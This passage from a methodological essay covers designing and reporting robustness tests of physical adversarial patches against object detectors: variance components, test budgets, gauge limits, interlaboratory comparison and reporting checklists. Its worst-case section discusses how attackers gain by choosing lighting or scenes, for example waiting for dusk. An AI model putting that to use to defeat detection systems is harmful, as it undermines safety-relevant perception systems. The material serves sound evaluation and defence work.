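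The interval may be too narrow, because it comes from resampling the five models while keeping the four benchmarks fixed. Gringras also projects a coefficient of 0.51 for a larger study with eight configurations and twelve benchmarks, but the estimate behind that projection is so uncertain that the projection is a weak basis for a budget.

The invented laboratory has a milder version of this problem. With six patches, its coefficient of 0.85 has an approximate 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.98. The coefficient for absolute scores is even less certain, and would fall from 0.63 to 0.10 if the lighting component were at its upper limit.

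### Where to spend the next run

The table compares plans for testing six patches, again with an hour per setup and five minutes per run. "Levels" is the number of operators, cameras, scenes and lightings, which is the same for all four.

| Setups | Levels | Placements per setup | Hours | Standard error, one patch | Standard error, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
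| 9 | 3 | 20 | 99 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| 81 | 3 | 2 | 162 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 13.5 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 24 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| 25 | 5 | 1 | 37.5 | 5.9 | 4.6 |

More placements hardly help, and more frames would help even less. The laboratory needed two placements per setup to estimate the repeat variance. Now that it has an estimate, it can drop the second placement and use the 4.5 hours this saves for three more setups.

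New setups have to include new conditions. According to the model, building all 81 combinations of the same three operators, three cameras, three scenes and three lightings would take nine times as long as the original plan and gain almost nothing. In practice, the larger plan would help if errors in building the setups inflated the original estimates, because it would average those errors out.

The four sources don't deserve equal effort either. Doubling the number of lightings to six, in 18 setups with one placement each, lowers the standard error for one patch to 6.5 points, while doubling the number of operators lowers it only to 7.5. Extra lightings would also make the estimate of the lighting component more precise.

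Hardy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about agent benchmarks, which people usually enlarge by adding tasks. They had data from only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, so even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the coefficient for ranking models by at most about 0.10. On one benchmark, the coefficient would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. In the patch test, unlimited placements in one setup would raise the ranking coefficient from 0.64 to 0.66.

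A target coefficient can also require more testing than is practical. Hung obtained a coefficient of 0.348 with five prompt formats and calculated that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. The patch laboratory could reach 0.90 for rankings with the 25 setups in the table, but reaching 0.80 for absolute scores would take seven levels of each source and 49 setups.

### Do manufacturing limits apply?

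Manufacturers have fixed limits for deciding whether a measuring system is good enough. Hoffa and Laux give those of the Automotive Industry Action Group. Measurement variation below 10% of the tolerance, the range of sizes the customer allows, is acceptable. Between 10% and 30% may be acceptable, depending on the application and the cost, and anything above 30% is unacceptable. A patch has no tolerance, but manufacturers commonly apply the same limits to measurement variation as a percentage of total study variation. A second rule requires the system to distinguish at least five categories of part, calculated as

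$$1.41 \times \frac{\text{standard deviation between parts}}{\text{standard deviation of measurement}}$$

and rounded down.

A single run of the patch test fails both rules. Measurement contributes 180 of the total variance of 280. The first rule compares standard deviations, so the result is √(180/280), or 80%. The second formula gives 1.05, so the test distinguishes only one category and can't reliably separate strong patches from weak ones.

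This verdict is partly unfair. A factory may measure a part only once before shipping or scrapping it, so the precision of a single measurement matters. A laboratory can average many runs before drawing a conclusion, so the limits should apply to the average. For ranking patches, averaging over the nine setups gives 39% and three categories. The plan with 49 setups would meet both limits, with 26% and five categories.

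The number of categories also depends heavily on the sample. Hoffa and Laux's first instrument distinguished only one category among ten nearly identical parts. They then put the same laser probe on a better machine and measured a more varied sample, including two parts from an older version of the mould, in which the height difference being measured was designed to be 14 micrometres instead of 10. The new setup distinguished 74 categories, although the standard deviation of measurement had fallen by only 29%. Without the two older parts, it distinguished 12. A patch laboratory could improve its result in the same way by adding a few useless patches to the sample. But for single runs to reach five categories, the patches' score drops would need a standard deviation of 48 points, and the maximum for drops between 0 and 100 is 50.

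The most serious objection to the limits is that the laboratory can meet them by narrowing the test. If it never changed its setup, a single run would have a measurement variation of 24% and distinguish five categories, so it would pass. But nobody would know whether the results held under another lamp. In a factory, variation between operators is a defect that training or a better fixture may remove. Much of the variation between lightings, however, is a property of the attack, and it would still occur outside the laboratory even if the test used only one lighting.

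The limits are therefore reasonable for steps the laboratory can improve, such as placing the patch, but not for the whole test. A more useful standard is the smallest difference that would change a decision. Gringras set this margin at 2 percentage points for the safety benchmarks and called two configurations equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for their difference lay within it. If the margin for patches were 10 points, a laboratory using the nine-setup plan could almost never show that two patches are equally strong, because the 90% interval extends 9.7 points on each side of the estimated difference.

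### Comparing laboratories

ISO 5725 describes a laboratory's test result as the sum of three terms: the general mean, a laboratory effect and the random error under repeatability conditions. The laboratory effect is the same for every repeat within a laboratory, so only a comparison between laboratories can reveal it.

Suppose many laboratories test one patch, each with its own operator, camera, scene and lighting. With the invented components, the variance between laboratories is 171 and the repeatability variance is 9. ISO multiplies a standard deviation by 2.8 to get a limit that the difference between two single results should exceed only 5% of the time. For two runs in one laboratory, the limit is 2.8 × √9 = 8.4 points. For runs in two laboratories, it is 2.8 × √(171 + 9) = 38 points, so one laboratory could report a drop of 20 points and another a drop of 55 without either having made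 a mistake.

If all the laboratories used the same camera and lamp, the limit could fall to about 23 points, but the claim would apply only to that camera and lamp. Alternatively, every laboratory could test a common reference patch and report how much stronger or weaker its own patch is. When one laboratory tests patch A and another tests patch B, each in one setup with two placements, using the reference patch lowers the standard error of the comparison from 18.7 to 14.9 points. The reduction is modest because the reference patch adds interactions of its own.

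*Estimating the repeatability and reproducibility of an AI-embedded measuring device* draws on ISO 5725 for a vehicle camera with an AI model that inspects road markings, a setup similar to a patch test. It argues that an accuracy score such as F1, which summarises a model's hits and errors on labelled data, does not guarantee that the device will work at a new site. The same objection applies to an attack success rate from one room. The analogy is limited because the detector in a patch test is also the target of the attack, whereas the model in road inspection is only part of the instrument that measures the marking. Two laboratories that test a patch with different detectors are therefore measuring different quantities. They should run the same version of the detector, and can rule out software differences by exchanging recordings and scoring each other's.

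Determining which laboratory is right is harder. VTI (2025), the Swedish road research institute, compared road-survey vehicles with a dedicated reference system and with the average of all participants, excluding outliers. Patch tests have no equivalent reference system, so laboratories can only be compared with their average. This comparison can reveal an unusual laboratory but not an error that all the laboratories share.

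### Average and worst case

So far we have treated variation between lighting conditions as noise around an average, but an attacker may be able to choose the lighting. Someone with a projector can wait until dusk, and someone wearing a patch can pick the entrance where the lamp most helps the attack. In the stop-sign experiment by Lovisotto and colleagues, the success rates at the three light levels average 71%, but an attacker who waits for the dimmest level gets 100%.

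The variance components that widen the error bar on the average also give a rough estimate of how much an attacker gains by choosing the conditions. For a given patch, lighting and its interaction have a combined standard deviation of √89 = 9.4 points. If the effects are normally distributed, the best of ten randomly chosen lightings is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 14.5 points, above the mean. A patch that averages 36 points would therefore reach about 50 if an attacker can choose among ten lightings, and about 62 if the attacker can also choose among ten scenes.

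How much the attacker can choose is disputable. *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Hamon and Junklewitz, 2023) treats real-world influences on an attack as outside the attacker's direct control. Yuan and Zhang point out that the patch is fixed after deployment, and its effect then depends on the camera's path, the distance, the target's pose and the surroundings. For a sticker on a road sign, the attacker may choose the sign but not the weather or the approaching car. A tester should therefore decide for each source of variation whether the attacker controls it. If the attacker controls the lighting but not the camera, the relevant figure is the average over cameras under the lighting most favourable to the attacker.

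An average robustness figure should also weight conditions by how often they occur, but frequency hardly matters for a worst-case figure if the attacker can wait for favorable conditions.

A small variance component does not rule out a serious worst case. In Gringras's data, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, yet it changed one model's score on one benchmark by as much as 47.5 percentage points. A patch that fails under almost every lamp but works perfectly under one could also have a small lighting component.

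The components also can't replace a search for the worst case. The calculation with ten lightings assumes a normal distribution. Three lightings are too few to confirm that assumption, and it is least reliable at the extremes. A tester who cares about the worst case should test more conditions near the most damaging one found so far. The largest score drop in the results is also partly luck. If all nine setups were equally favourable, placement errors alone would make the highest of the nine averages about 3 points too high. Rebuilding that setup and repeating the test corrects for this, and the new result is an estimated lower bound on what the attacker can achieve.

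### What a report should contain

NIST, in a 2026 report on AI benchmarks, AI 800-3, says that evaluators often average the question scores without making clear which kind of accuracy they are estimating: accuracy on those questions or on a wider population of similar ones. Patch tests leave the same ambiguity when they give a success rate without naming the cameras and lighting it is supposed to cover. A reader needs the following to interpret a result or reuse it:

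- The claim, with the operators, cameras, scenes and lighting it covers, and which of these the analysis treats as fixed.
- The plan, including the number of setups, placements and frames, and which steps the operator redid for each repeat.
- The conditions. Bagley and colleagues list the target's pose and clothing, the scene, the lighting, and the patch's location, scale and orientation. The camera settings, the printer, the detector version and any threshold belong here too.
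- The score of every run, with the baselines, the blank and random patches, and any excluded runs.
- The variance components with their intervals, the method of estimation, and any negative estimates that the analyst set to zero.
- Separate standard errors for one patch's score and for the difference between two patches.
- The results under each condition, the worst case after a repeat test, and whether an attacker could choose it.
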